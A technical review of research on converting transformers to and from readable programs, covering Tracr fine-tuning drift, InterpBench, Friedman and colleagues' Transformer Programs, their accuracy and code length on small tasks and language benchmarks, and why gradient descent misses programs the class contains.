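|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an array element | 6 | 4 | 4 | 37% |
| Add 1 to every element | 40 | 16 | 34 | 84% |
| Swap two elements | 10 | 6 | 6 | 27% |
| Find the k-th item of a linked list | 18 | 11 | 10 | 19% |
| Add two numbers | 20 | 9 | 6 | 12% |
| Sort | 38 | 18 | 9.5 | 74% |

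In some runs, gradient descent replaced the original program with a different one. The third task from the bottom uses a linked list, which stores the address of the next item with each item, and the original program followed these addresses one by one. In the training data, the items always sat next to each other in memory, starting right after three cells of settings. One learned program computed the address of the kth item's value directly, by adding 3 to k, subtracting 1 from k, and adding the two results to get 2k + 2. For the third item, this gives cell 8, which is where the value is. The important choices ended at probabilities of about 0.99, so the new program was as legible as the old one. It also contained two useless instructions. Removing them would have required coordinated changes to several rows at once, which gradient descent rarely achieves through small independent changes.

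Training on lookup and swap always ended in sharp choices, but on other tasks some networks relied on blends of several choices. Suppose the controller's scores for three registers are (20, 5, −20) on one line and (−20, 5, 20) on another. The first line picks register 1 and the second picks register 3. If the machine is half on each line, the scores average to (0, 5, 0), and it picks register 2 with a probability of about 0.99. The blend acts as an extra line of code that is in neither row. When only the jump instructions are blended like this, an exact program can still run in the same number of steps, but it needs more lines than the matrix has rows.

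The task of adding 1 to every element had the highest success rate and the least convertible result. The learned network took 16 steps, compared with 34 for the best program that Bunel and colleagues could devise. It did this by writing partly to several memory cells at once, which no discrete program in their language can do. Its confidence in the answers was about 0.9, enough to count as correct. Bunel and colleagues state that no equally efficient program can be recovered from such weights, so, as in the two-input example, the improvement is limited to networks that can't be converted to programs.

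### Fine-tuning a compiled counter

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing drift in compiled transformers. The researchers used Tracr to compile a network that counts the a's in a string, then trained it to count b's instead. They compiled a second network to find the fifth-largest letter in a string, then trained it to find the letter at a different rank. Each network had three blocks, with one attention head per block. Training lasted 10,000 steps.

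Like Bunel and colleagues, Jain and colleagues had to disturb the compiled weights before training. Most of the weights in a Tracr network are zero, which made training unstable, with sudden spikes in the gradient. They added random noise to every weight, too little to hurt performance. As a result, the network was near its program class when training began, but no longer in it.

The outcome depended heavily on the learning rate, the η in the gradient step.

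| Learning rate | Counts b's correctly | Finds the letter at the new rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 52.6% |
| 0.001 | 27.2% | 28.5% |
| 0.0001 | 28.7% | 91.1% |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the counting network learned to attend to b's but kept attending to a's. When Jain and colleagues trained it to count a's again, the old skill came back quickly, even at a rate of 0.0001. It did not come back quickly after training at 0.1. The ranking network's compiled program first works out the order of the letters and then reads off one of them. Training at the smallest rate changed which letter the network read and left the ordering intact, which was enough to reach 91.1%. Every larger rate damaged the ordering, and the network still learned the task well only at the largest.

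Jain and colleagues also tried training data with a shortcut. The number of b's always exceeded the number of a's by the same amount, so a network could count a's as before and add a constant. At a rate of 0.01, the network got 98.3% of answers right on strings with this pattern and 0.2% on strings without it. It had learned a small change on top of the old program, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. Deleting a single weight could raise its accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 percentage points.

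Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters what a network can already do. This is only partly reassuring for a convertible network, because they tested whether old skills survive under a wrapper, and a surviving skill does not make the weights decompilable. A network that attends to both a's and b's but whose output reflects only the b's contains leftovers of the compiled program, mixed with changes that did not come from a compiler. Still, the results suggest that drift may often be small and local, in which case a converter might recover most of the program and identify the few weights that no longer fit.

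There is still little direct evidence of what gradient descent does to compiled weights. Nobody seems to have compiled a program into a transformer, trained it on ordinary data without constraints, and published regular measurements of how far the weights were from the nearest program and how much performance would drop if they were rounded. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains an existing language model to reproduce a Tracr network's internal vectors layer by layer, so the model never has compiled weights that could drift. Friedman and colleagues tried convertible networks that start from partly hand-written solutions, and work on vector symbolic architectures, which compute with long vectors, has tracked drift in the vectors' lengths, but neither measures how compiled transformer weights change during unconstrained training.

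### Holding the structure while the weights change

One can also let the weights leave the class but try to keep the program's structure. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) does this to make networks with known programs and realistic weights, which serve as test cases for interpretability methods. Tracr networks also have known programs, but their many zeros and separate slots make them unlike networks produced by ordinary training.

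They started with a compiled Tracr network and a new transformer with more attention heads, and assigned each working part of the compiled network to a part of the new one. During training, they ran both networks on one input, but replaced the output of a part in the compiled network, and of its counterpart in the new one, with what each would have produced on a second input. For the program that computes the fraction of x's so far, for example, the first input could be "xac" and the second "aax". If the new network follows the program, both networks should still give the same answer after the replacement, so the training loss penalises any difference.

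Swaps of this sort never touch the spare parts of the new network, so they can miss extra computation there. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2. The assigned part could compute this while two spare parts add x and −x, which cancel out. The network would pass every test and still contain computation that the program lacks. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which applies when swapping the output of a spare part changes the answer. Several spare parts strongly affected the output in networks trained without this penalty, while spare parts had little effect in networks trained with it, much as in the compiled originals.

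They trained 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right answer every time on held-out inputs, and later extended the collection to 86. In the example they show, the weights of a feed-forward matrix are distributed almost as they are in an ordinarily trained network, and very differently from those in the compiled matrix, which are mostly zeros. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor, which is long for networks this small. Someone also had to write each program first.

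By the strictest standard, these networks are not convertible. Their weights are neither in Tracr's class nor near it, so a converter that reads the program from the weights would find nothing. But the networks do much more than give the right answers. Their main parts pass information the way the program prescribes, so a network can leave the class completely and still follow the program at the level of whole heads and feed-forward layers. Nothing inside those parts is fixed, and the evidence comes from sampled inputs. When Gupta and colleagues set the output of spare parts to zero instead of swapping it, some of those parts did affect the answer. They note that this may mean the circuits are not entirely faithful to the program, but also that many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test. The training penalty allows spare parts to contribute a constant, which zeroing would remove.

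Matching answers alone would be much weaker evidence. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two Tracr programs that detect the letter a followed directly by b. One checks both letters with a single joint rule, and the other checks each letter separately, then combines the results. The two networks agree at all 98 positions in the 30 strings of one to four a's and b's, so their answers on these strings can't reveal which program a network contains.

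Some encouraging evidence suggests that a change of coordinates might bring a drifted network back. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses the InterpBench method to train 100 variants of each of six programs. All six check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting duplicates. The study measures how well a linear map can turn one network's internal vectors into another's, and scores pairs from 0 (easy to tell apart) to 1 (indistinguishable). Variants of the same program scored high. Pairs from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting program and a counting program averaged 0.01.

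Networks trained to follow the same program thus seem to differ mostly by a linear change of coordinates, even when their sizes and weights are different. But the match is approximate, so even the right linear map would leave errors that have to be rounded away. The comparison also requires other networks that are known to follow the program.

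## Transformer Programs: training inside the program class

Friedman and colleagues avoid drift by leaving gradient descent very few free weights to adjust. Nearly everything in their network is a choice from a fixed set of options, such as which variable a head reads, and training adjusts the probability of each option. Picking the most likely option for every choice gives a valid program at any point in training. They call the result a Transformer Program.

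### The parts of the network

The residual stream starts with the token and the position, each in a block of k slots with one slot set to 1 and the rest to 0, as in Tracr. To read a variable, a head multiplies each block by a gate and sums the results. One gate is 1 and the others are 0, so the head gets an exact copy of one block. The head has a separate set of gates for each of its query, key and value.

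Each head writes its output to a new block at the end of the stream and never adds to an existing one. A network with L layers of H such heads therefore ends with a stream (2 + L × H) × k numbers wide, and heads in later layers can read more variables than those in earlier layers.

The table that pairs each query value with one key value is a k-by-k matrix P of zeros and ones, with a single 1 in each row. If q is the query block at one position and c is the key block at another, the attention score between them is

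score = q · P · cᵀ

which is 1 if P pairs the two values and 0 if it doesn't. A head must read exactly one position, so the network needs rules for several matches and for none. With several, the nearest wins, because the network multiplies each score by a factor that shrinks with distance. A position reads itself only if nothing else matches. If no position matches, the head reads the start marker.

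A head that reads one position cannot count, so half of the heads in the main experiments on short tasks are numerical, meaning they add up the values at all matching positions. In the first layer every value is 1, which makes the sum a count. Later numerical heads can add up earlier counts. The results are always whole numbers with a known maximum, so the converter can list every value that a later part of the network might receive.

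Each feed-forward unit reads two variables and writes a new one. During training, it is a small neural network with a hidden layer and unrestricted weights. The converter runs this network on every pair of input values (k² pairs if each variable can take k values) and records the outputs in a lookup table.

Finally, a classifier adds up the scores that every variable contributes to each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total. These scores remain ordinary real numbers, so each program comes with a table of learned weights that a reader also has to understand.

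### Training a choice

For each menu, the network stores a number z for every option. At each training step it turns these numbers into shares by a method called Gumbel-softmax sampling:

yᵢ = exp((zᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

Here yᵢ is the share of option i, each g is a fresh random number from the Gumbel distribution, and τ is the temperature. Suppose a head can read three variables, and their values of z + g are 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 3, the shares are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, so the head reads a blend of all three. At 0.01, the first variable gets almost the entire share. The shares change smoothly with z, so gradient descent can adjust z. The network relaxes hard attention in the same way.

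On the short tasks, the temperature falls by about 2.3% per pass through the data, from 3.0 to 0.01 over 250 passes. It reaches 1 after about 48 passes and 0.17 after 125. Early in training, every option has some influence on the output and receives a gradient. Late in training, the network behaves almost like a discrete program.

Lowering the temperature does not settle the choice by itself, because the random numbers keep changing. If the stored values of z are 2, 1 and 0, the first option ranks first only 67% of the time, even at the lowest temperature. Training has to push the values further apart. When it ends, the network drops the random numbers and keeps the option with the highest z for each choice, which can reduce accuracy. On the short tasks, the whole process took five to fifteen minutes per network on one graphics card.

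The converter then prints Python. Each head becomes a function that branches on the query value, and query values that match the same key share a branch. A lookup table becomes a list of exceptions followed by a default, which is its most common output. The converter also replaces internal numbers with the tokens they stand for where possible, and removes branches that can never run.

### Tracing a program with two heads

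The smallest example in *Learning Transformer Programs* has two layers with one attention head each and no feed-forward units. The heads can only look backwards. The input alternates between letters and numbers. At each letter, the network must output the number that followed the same letter earlier, or "unknown" if the letter is new. For "a1b2b2a", the answer at the final a is 1.

The first head learned to use position as both query and key, and token as the value. Its code has a branch for each position, and the one for position 2 is:

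```
if q_position in {2}:
    return k_position == 1
```

Position 3 reads position 2 in the same way, and so on, so the head copies the previous token. The second head uses the current token as its query and the first head's output as its key:

```
if token in {"a"}:
    return attn_1_output == "a"
if token in {"b"}:
    return attn_1_output == "b"
```

At an a, this head looks for a position that comes right after an a, and copies the token there. On the example input, the two heads produce:

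```
position       0      1      2      3      4      5      6      7
token          start  a      1      b      2      b      2      a
first head     start  start  a      1      b      2      b      2
second head    start  start  start  start  start  2      start  1
```

The token at position 7 is a. The only earlier position where the first head found an a is position 2, and the token there is 1. At position 3, b appears for the first time, so the second head defaults to the start marker, which the classifier turns into "unknown". If the input ended in b, positions 4 and 6 would both match, and the second head would read position 6 because it is nearer.

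The program answered every held-out test example correctly. In its code, position 9, the last one, mistakenly copies from position 0 instead of position 8. The mistake is harmless because no later position needs that value, so it could not be seen in the accuracy figures. Interpretability researchers had already found the program's two-step pattern in ordinary transformers, where they call it an induction head.

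### Accuracy on short tasks

Friedman and colleagues next trained networks on the seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to demonstrate RASP, with inputs of at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the bracket tasks. They tried several network sizes with five random starts each, and reported the test accuracy of the network that did best on validation data. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 such networks over a wider range of sizes. They also measured how often the whole answer was right, because a single wrong entry can make a sorted list incorrect. All the figures are percentages.

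| Task | Required output at each position | Tokens right, original | Tokens right, retrained | Whole answers right, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | The input backwards | 99.79 | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Histogram | How often this token occurs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Double histogram | How many distinct tokens occur equally often | 98.40 | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Sort | The input in order | 99.83 | 100 | 100 |
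| Most-frequent | The distinct tokens, commonest first | 75.69 | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Dyck-1 | Whether the brackets so far are balanced, unfinished or broken | 99.30 | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Dyck-2 | The same with two types of bracket | 99.09 | 99.35 | 95.75 |

The two measures are nearly equal on most tasks, but on Most-frequent the network gets more than 80% of tokens right while solving fewer than 20% of problems.

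These are the best results of many runs, so a typical run may score lower. On Double histogram, Lee and colleagues measured whole-answer accuracies from 32.0% to 97.5%, depending on the random start. *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) retrained the original design on this task and got only 66.78% of tokens right. The student reproduction, *Learning Transformer Programs even better* (Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues), mostly matched or beat the published figures. It also found a small inconsistency: the best Histogram network has one layer, although the search supposedly covered only two and three.

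Some of the accuracy comes from choosing the right components in advance. Without numerical heads and numerical lookup tables, accuracy fell to 83.20% on Histogram, 55.89% on Double histogram and 64.13% on Most-frequent, while the other four tasks barely changed. Ordinary transformers did better than convertible ones on most tasks, and the gap grew sharply on longer inputs. The histogram tasks were the exception, perhaps because counting is built into the convertible network.

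A program with a perfect test score could still be wrong. One Histogram program that Lee and colleagues trained got every test example right but answered 6 when given seven copies of the digit 4. The code showed that the program counted seven correctly, but its classifier could only answer 1 to 6 because no training example had needed a 7. A second Histogram network, tested on all 335,922 possible inputs, failed on 42. In 36 of those, the largest count was six, which was an available answer, so the missing label was only part of the problem. After retraining with more examples of large counts, networks from all five random starts passed the exhaustive test.

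Sorting programs were harder to repair. One that had scored 100% turned six 3s into a 1 followed by five 3s. Only one of about 30 retraining runs with altered data produced a network that sorted all 19,530 possible inputs.

The printed code helped most with diagnosis. Running a network on every possible input doesn't require a program, and is feasible here only because the tasks are tiny. The researchers also used a logic solver that searches for errors in a formal description of the network. For Double histogram, the solver took about 100 minutes on inputs of seven tokens, including the start marker, and did not finish within eight hours on inputs of eight. Running the program on all 279,936 inputs of that length showed whether it made any errors.

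### Names, questions and reviews

The main language test was CoNLL-2003, a task of tagging names in news text. Friedman and colleagues gave each word four variables with 32 possible values each, so that training could sort the vocabulary into categories. Both the convertible and the standard network started from GloVe vectors, which represent each word as 300 numbers based on the words it tends to occur with in a large body of text.

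The convertible network had a higher F1 score than the standard transformer, 76.1 against 70.5, because it found more of the names, 71.8% against 62.7%. A baseline that gives each word its most common tag found 55.1% and had an F1 score of 66.2. Between 80% and 83% of the names that each system reported were right. Lai-Dang and colleagues repeated the comparison and got a larger F1 gap, 75.8 against 66.6.

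The convertible network needed a wider stream than the standard transformer, with 736 numbers per word by the end compared with 128. It began with four word variables and the position, and its two layers together added sixteen head outputs and two lookup-table outputs, for a total of 23 variables of 32 values each.

Friedman and colleagues accurately describe their networks as on par with standard transformers of comparable size, but a standard transformer of that size and training is a weak baseline. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *TENER*, report 89.57 on the same task for a plain transformer that also started from GloVe vectors. It had the advantage of a component that reads the letters of each word and another that checks whether neighbouring tags fit together. The networks in the parity test had no spelling information. Their vocabulary was limited to the 10,000 most common words,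 and they treated every other word as the same unknown one, which is a serious handicap when the task is to find names.

Models pretrained on large amounts of text score higher still. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) list 91.70 for a tagger built on BERT, a language model from 2018, and 93.85 for a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion weights. In *NameTag 3 Models*, the Prague linguistics institute ÚFAL lists 94.10 for its May 2026 tagger. The convertible network scores 18 points lower than that. The parity test left out sentences of more than about 30 words, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

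Most of the shortfall seems to come from the limited input and simple design that both networks in the parity test shared, rather than from lack of pretraining. The standard transformer in that test scored 23.6 points below the ÚFAL tagger and 19 points below the plain transformer that Yan and colleagues trained. How much the program class itself would reduce a better-equipped network's performance is unknown, because none of these experiments gave a convertible network access to spelling or pretraining.

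The restriction may even suit this task. Yan and colleagues found that plain transformers are unusually bad at tagging names, and improved theirs by making it sensitive to direction and concentrating its attention on fewer words. A convertible head has both properties by design, because its table can select the previous position and it reads one word at a time.

Results were closer on four text classification tests. In each, the network averaged its final vectors over all the words, and a classifier used the average to label the text. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes, for comparison, a simple statistical model that ignores word order.

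| Test | Word counts only | Standard transformer | Convertible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a question (TREC) | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Positive or negative film review (MR) | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Subjective or objective sentence (Subj) | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| Topic of a news item (AG News) | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

Three of these tests are poor measures of how much performance is lost by keeping a network convertible, because word counts alone come within about two points of the best score. The question test is the only one where a network gains much by relating words to one another, and the convertible network scored 3 points below the standard transformer on it. That difference is uncertain, because when Lai-Dang and colleagues reran the test, the convertible network scored 84.2 and the standard transformer scored 83.4, which was 5.2 points lower than in the original experiment.

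### How readable the programs are

The printed programs are long for what they do. Friedman and colleagues counted the lines in the best program for each short task, before and after pruning. Pruning merges branches and removes ones that can't run, so the shorter program still computes exactly what the network does.

| Task | Lines of Python | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 1,893 | 713 |
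| Histogram | 324 | 160 |
| Double histogram | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sort | 1,503 | 635 |
| Most-frequent | 1,880 | 666 |
| Dyck-1 | 9,975 | 892 |
| Dyck-2 | 5,406 | 733 |

By contrast, Friedman and colleagues needed three lines of code when they adapted the RASP reversal program to their network by hand. The totals in the table include the basic library functions, but those account for only a small part of the difference. The bracket programs are the longest, probably because their variables have 16 possible values instead of 8, so a lookup table over two of them has 256 entries instead of 64. Pruning removes 91% of the Dyck-1 program but still leaves a lot of code for checking one type of bracket.

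Length matters more here because the code doesn't follow a recognisable method. In the sorting program, the head mentioned earlier looks for a 1 when filling positions 1 and 2, and for a 4 when filling positions 3 to 6. If it finds the digit, the classifier raises that digit's score at those positions. This is a reasonable heuristic, since small digits usually end up near the front of a short sorted list, and the program gets its answers by adding up many such heuristics.

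The usual RASP sorting program is awkward to write in this class because it counts how many tokens are smaller than each token, which requires a "less than" test. A table with one entry per row can pair 5 with 4, but not with everything below 5. Friedman and colleagues tried allowing several entries per row. In preliminary experiments, the networks were about as accurate as before, but their programs were harder to understand.

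Other parts of the code make more sense. In the Dyck-2 program, one head copies the previous bracket, and a lookup table outputs 13 if an opening bracket is followed directly by a closing bracket of the wrong type, as in "(}". A head in the second layer then searches for a 13, which signals to later positions that the string is already broken. A reader can follow this, but only after working out what 13 stands for.

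Variables in the name-tagging program have the same problem. One head copies the previous word's category, and the category named V03 makes a place name more likely. V03 contains "at" and "In", which makes sense, but also "Saturday" and "match".

The classifier makes whole programs harder to follow than their parts. Lee and colleagues traced a Most-frequent program on the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, where the answer should be 4, 3, 1. The program returned 4, 4, 1. For the second place, one head had correctly counted four 4s, and everything else in the program slightly favoured the right answer:

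| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The code for the count is correct. The mistake comes from how the learned weights use it, and nothing in the Python explains those weights. This program has 64 heads, 32 lookup tables and 2,145 lines. Lee and colleagues could explain individual wrong answers, but they did not work out how the program ranks tokens. Oosterlaar and colleagues also gave up on tracing how information flows through their programs, though they note that they had little experience with RASP. Friedman and colleagues suggest reading the larger programs as collections of small, separately understandable features, but concede that the result can still be complicated and unintuitive.

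Lai-Dang and colleagues produced shorter programs by changing both the training method and the attention heads. Their question-classification program fell from 5,520 lines to 827, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6%. The name-tagging program shrank only from 991 lines to 916. They count active rules as lines, so these figures can't be compared with those in the table above. Their heads blend the usual table with a continuous score, in proportions set by a small neural network. The code excerpts they print contain only the tables, so it is unclear whether the shorter programs still reproduce their networks exactly. When Lee and colleagues implemented this method for Most-frequent, average token accuracy dropped from 81.8% to 65.0%.

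Some of these tasks have clearer programs than the learned ones. Lee and colleagues wrote a three-layer sorting program that counts each value, adds up the counts from the smallest value onwards, and looks up which value belongs at each position. Their two-layer program for Most-frequent uses a lookup table that holds the answer for every combination of counts and first positions. The table's size grows roughly as N to the power V, for inputs of N tokens and V possible values, and it reads far more than the two variables that Friedman and colleagues allow each table. Gradient descent minimizes a loss that depends only on the answers, so the loss is no lower for a clean sorting method than for many weak guesses that together give the same answers.

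## Why training misses programs that the class contains

Convertible networks that do well on small tasks do much worse on slightly larger ones. When Friedman and colleagues raised the maximum input length from 8 to 16, accuracy fell moderately, and it fell further when they also raised the vocabulary size from 8 to 16. Standard transformers also lost accuracy, but less, and in the hardest setting they were more than 50 percentage points ahead. Either the class has no good program for the larger tasks, or it has one that training doesn't find.

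The search gets harder as each variable takes more values. Counted as before, a first-layer head has about 134 million possible settings when each variable has 8 values, and about 1.5 × 10²⁰ when each has 16. Gradient descent doesn't try the settings one by one, but with more options, each starts with a smaller share of the mixture.

Too few examples could also cause failures, since the training set stayed at 16,000 inputs while the number of possible inputs grew enormously. But this is not the main cause, at least for reversal. As Oosterlaar and colleagues raised the maximum string length from 10 to 20, 30 and 40 tokens, the networks failed even on the strings they were trained on.

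### Setting parts of the reversal program by hand

Reversal is a good test case because the class contains a short program that does it perfectly. The first head copies the end marker's position to every position. A lookup table then subtracts each token's position from the end marker's position, and the second head fetches the token at the resulting position. In "abc", the letters are at positions 1 to 3 and the end marker is at 4, so the subtraction gives 3, 2, 1 and the output is "cba".

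Friedman and colleagues built a network of exactly the size this program needs, two layers with one head each, for a vocabulary and maximum length of 16. They initialized some weights to match the program and the rest at random, then trained all of them for 100 passes through the data. The lookup table and the final classifier always started at random. The accompanying table shows which other parts did, and the percentage of tokens the resulting program got right.

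| What else started at random | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.9 | 99.9 | 80.8 |
| The lookup table's choice of variables | 95.1 | 94.1 | 95.3 |
| The first head's matching table | 99.1 | 83.9 | 78.2 |
| The first head's choice of variables | 35.5 | 44.1 | 41.8 |
| The second head's matching table | 37.9 | 40.3 | 18.5 |
| The second head's choice of variables | 17.1 | 13.7 | 20.2 |
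| Everything | 23.2 | 23.6 | 24.1 |

The class contains a perfect program, so none of the loss here comes from limited expressiveness. Training from a fully random start loses about 76 points to search and rounding combined. Even when every attention setting was correct at the start, one run in three ended 19 points short.

Friedman and colleagues conclude that training fails if even one attention component starts at random. Their conclusion holds for three of the four components but fits the first head's matching table poorly. Runs in which that table started at random averaged 87%, compared with 94% when no attention component did. With three runs of each kind, the difference could be chance.

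One possible reason is that training can learn this table a row at a time. Each row determines where one token looks for the end marker, so getting one row right improves the answers wherever that token occurs. The second head's table has to match the numbers the lookup table produces, which are still changing during training, and a wrong choice of variables spoils the answer at every position. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it agrees with Friedman and colleagues' suggestion that attention layers get stuck in local minima, where every small change makes the loss worse. Finding the string's length doesn't improve the answers until the second head can use it, and the second head can't learn to use the length until the first head finds it.

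A network that starts with all but one part correct can score lower after training than one that starts fully random. When only the second head's choice of variables was wrong at the start, all three runs scored below the networks with fully random starts.

### Larger networks and more data

Enlarging the class can lower accuracy, because training does not reliably find the best program. Lee and colleagues wrote bracket-checking programs with six layers, then trained six-layer networks on the same tasks. With one type of bracket, the five runs got between 90.2% and 97.6% of whole answers right, below the 98.6% of their best four-layer network. With two types, one run scored 96.5%, slightly above the best smaller network's 95.75%, and the other four scored between 81.9% and 91.7%. The six-layer networks had more than enough heads for the handwritten programs, although a program also needs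 variables with enough values and lookup tables with enough inputs.

More training data can also lower accuracy. On the task of listing tokens by frequency, Lee and colleagues requested 50,000 random examples instead of 20,000, and average token accuracy fell from 81.8% to 69.2%. Every run with the larger dataset did worse than all the runs with the smaller one.

Choosing the examples differently helped more. The best original network got 2.73% of answers completely right when adding one- or two-digit numbers. Lee and colleagues then drew 55% of the examples from pairs of two-digit numbers and used more examples overall. Accuracy rose to 58.48% with the same number of layers, heads and lookup tables, so most of the original failure was probably search loss. The comparison is imperfect because each variable also gained three possible values and the new test examples could repeat training examples.

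### What the language makes hard to express

Part of the gap to standard transformers may still come from lost expressiveness. Transformers limited to hard attention are proven to compute less than ordinary ones, but *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that ordinary attention can imitate hard attention if its queries and keys are scaled up enough. Tracr does this by multiplying scores by 100. In some constructions, though, the required factor grows with the input length and becomes unrealistically large.

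Numerical heads let Transformer Programs count, but the matching tables still can't express the "less than" test that the usual sorting program needs. The handwritten sorting program by Lee and colleagues gets the same result by using one numerical head per layer for every value that can occur. Three vocabulary entries are markers, so the program uses five heads per layer with a vocabulary of 8 and thirteen with a vocabulary of 16. The networks that Friedman and colleagues trained had at most four numerical heads per layer, so this program was not in the class they searched. That class may still have contained another perfect sorting program, since nobody has shown that thirteen heads are necessary. Whether the class contains a perfect program therefore depends on the size of the network as well as on the language.

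Addition has a similar problem with depth. If a column of digits adds up to 9, it produces a carry only if it receives one from the column to its right, which may depend on the column after that. Lee and colleagues' program passes carries along one layer at a time and needs n + 2 layers for numbers of n digits.

A richer matching rule would reduce these problems but make the programs harder to read. Friedman and colleagues considered letting each head score all matching keys and read the one with the highest score. For each query value, the program must then give an ordering of the keys instead of a single key. With 8 key values, 40,320 orderings are possible.

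Another option is to make counting and comparison basic operations of the language. In C-RASP, a counting version of RASP, a program with four rules can check whether brackets of one type are balanced. The first two rules count the opening and closing brackets so far, the third flags any position where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, and the fourth accepts the string if there are no flags and the counts are equal. The best program that Friedman and colleagues trained for nearly the same task has 892 lines after pruning.

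In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) search for C-RASP programs with simulated annealing instead of gradient descent. This method makes small random changes to a program and keeps those that improve it. Early on, it also keeps some that make the program worse, which helps it escape local minima. Finding and checking a program took at most 300 seconds in total on each benchmark, while training an ordinary transformer on some of them could take hours. But the benchmarks are small formal languages, and random changes would probably work poorly in a search for a program with thousands of rules.

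### When the training data fit the wrong program

C-RASP can't express parity, which is whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones. A transformer can compute parity at any length if it may use more layers for longer strings. In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) designed a language with loops and a compiler that turns its programs into transformers whose layers all share the same weights. One of their parity programs works from left to right. At each layer, the next position takes the parity from its left neighbour and flips it if its own digit is 1. On the input 1, 0, 1, the running parities are 1, 1 and 0, and the final 0 means that the number of ones is even. The program has only seven rules, but it needs one layer fewer than the length of the string.

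Shaw and colleagues trained eight versions of an ordinary transformer on strings of up to 20 digits and tested them on strings of up to 40. All eight got every answer right at the training lengths but scored between 49% and 65% on longer strings, where guessing gives 50%. One version, which scored 54%, had 40 layers with shared weights and had access to relative positions, so in principle it could have run the left-to-right program on every test string.

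Training could not fit the examples on reversal, but on parity it fit them perfectly with the wrong method. The networks behaved like a program that counts the ones and looks up whether the total is odd or even. That program needs a separate rule for each total, and training on strings of up to 20 digits provides no rule for a total of 21. Fitting the examples did not push gradient descent toward the left-to-right program, because both programs get every training example right.

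Shaw and colleagues then supplied the missing information by running a program on the training strings and recording every variable before and after each feed-forward layer. They trained a feed-forward layer to reproduce these steps and compiled the rest of the network. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Up to 20 digits | Longer strings | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, best of the eight on longer strings | 100 | 65 | 52 |
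| Steps of the left-to-right program, relative positions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Steps of the left-to-right program, numbered positions | 100 | 52 | 51 |
| Steps of the counting program | 100 | 78 | 50 |

Showing the network a program's steps was enough for it to learn the program only when the training strings used every part of it. With relative positions, "look one place to the left" is the same rule everywhere, so the network can learn all of it from short strings. But if positions are numbered and the training strings end before position 21, the network never learns what to do there.

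Another version of this result, also proven, is relevant to drift. Suppose a feed-forward layer trains on recorded steps, with a small penalty on the size of its weights. If removing each rule, or each condition of a rule, would change the result on at least one training example, then slightly changing any single compiled weight increases the loss. This guarantee fails if the training examples don't require some rule or condition. The theorem doesn't cover changes to several weights at once, and it doesn't guarantee that training from a random start will reach the compiled weights.

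These experiments used ordinary transformers, so requiring convertibility is not the only reason that training misses good programs. The networks behaved like the counting program, which has 31 rules but needs only one layer, rather than the left-to-right program, which has 7 rules, so training does not simply favour the shortest program. Training on recorded steps is of limited use for discovering programs, because someone must already have a program to record. The trained feed-forward layer is also not convertible, because its weights are unrestricted.

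The same pattern appeared on SCAN, the test of translating commands into actions. Shaw and colleagues' program solved every example but needed up to 512 layers for the longest ones. Ordinary transformers generalised poorly, and adding layers didn't help, even up to 256 in the part that reads the command and 256 in the part that writes the actions.

### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang and colleagues tried to improve both the search and the language by making three changes to Transformer Programs. The first affects how the network settles on a choice. The original method always gives every option some share. Sparsemax, an alternative, can set shares to exactly zero. In the earlier example with three variables at a temperature of 3, it would replace the shares of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 with 0.67, 0.33 and 0. At a temperature of 1 it would give the first option everything. The adaptive network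 starts with the original method and shifts to sparsemax as the temperature falls:

shares = (1 − α) × softmax shares + α × sparsemax shares

Here α rises from 0 to 1 between two chosen temperatures. The appendix gives these end values in the opposite order, presumably by mistake. The timing of such changes can matter a great deal. In a different program-learning system that also uses Gumbel-softmax, described in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), lowering the temperature too quickly severely reduced performance.

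The second change is the mixed attention mentioned earlier, which combines the matching table with continuous scores. The third adds positional information to the values that numerical heads sum, so identical tokens in different places can contribute different amounts.

The largest reported gain was on Double histogram, where accuracy rose from 66.78% to 91.81%. But the 66.78% is the low rerun score mentioned earlier, and the adaptive network still did worse than the 98.40% that Friedman and colleagues reported for the original design. The rerun used 10,000 training examples instead of 16,000, which may explain part of the difference.

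Accuracy on larger reversal and sorting tasks held up better than under the original design. Reversal accuracy was 99.99% at the smallest size, 83.11% with longer strings, and 59.35% with both longer strings and a larger vocabulary. Sorting accuracy was still 87.6% in the hardest setting. But the class contains a perfect reversal program at every size, so training falls about 40 points short of it at the largest.

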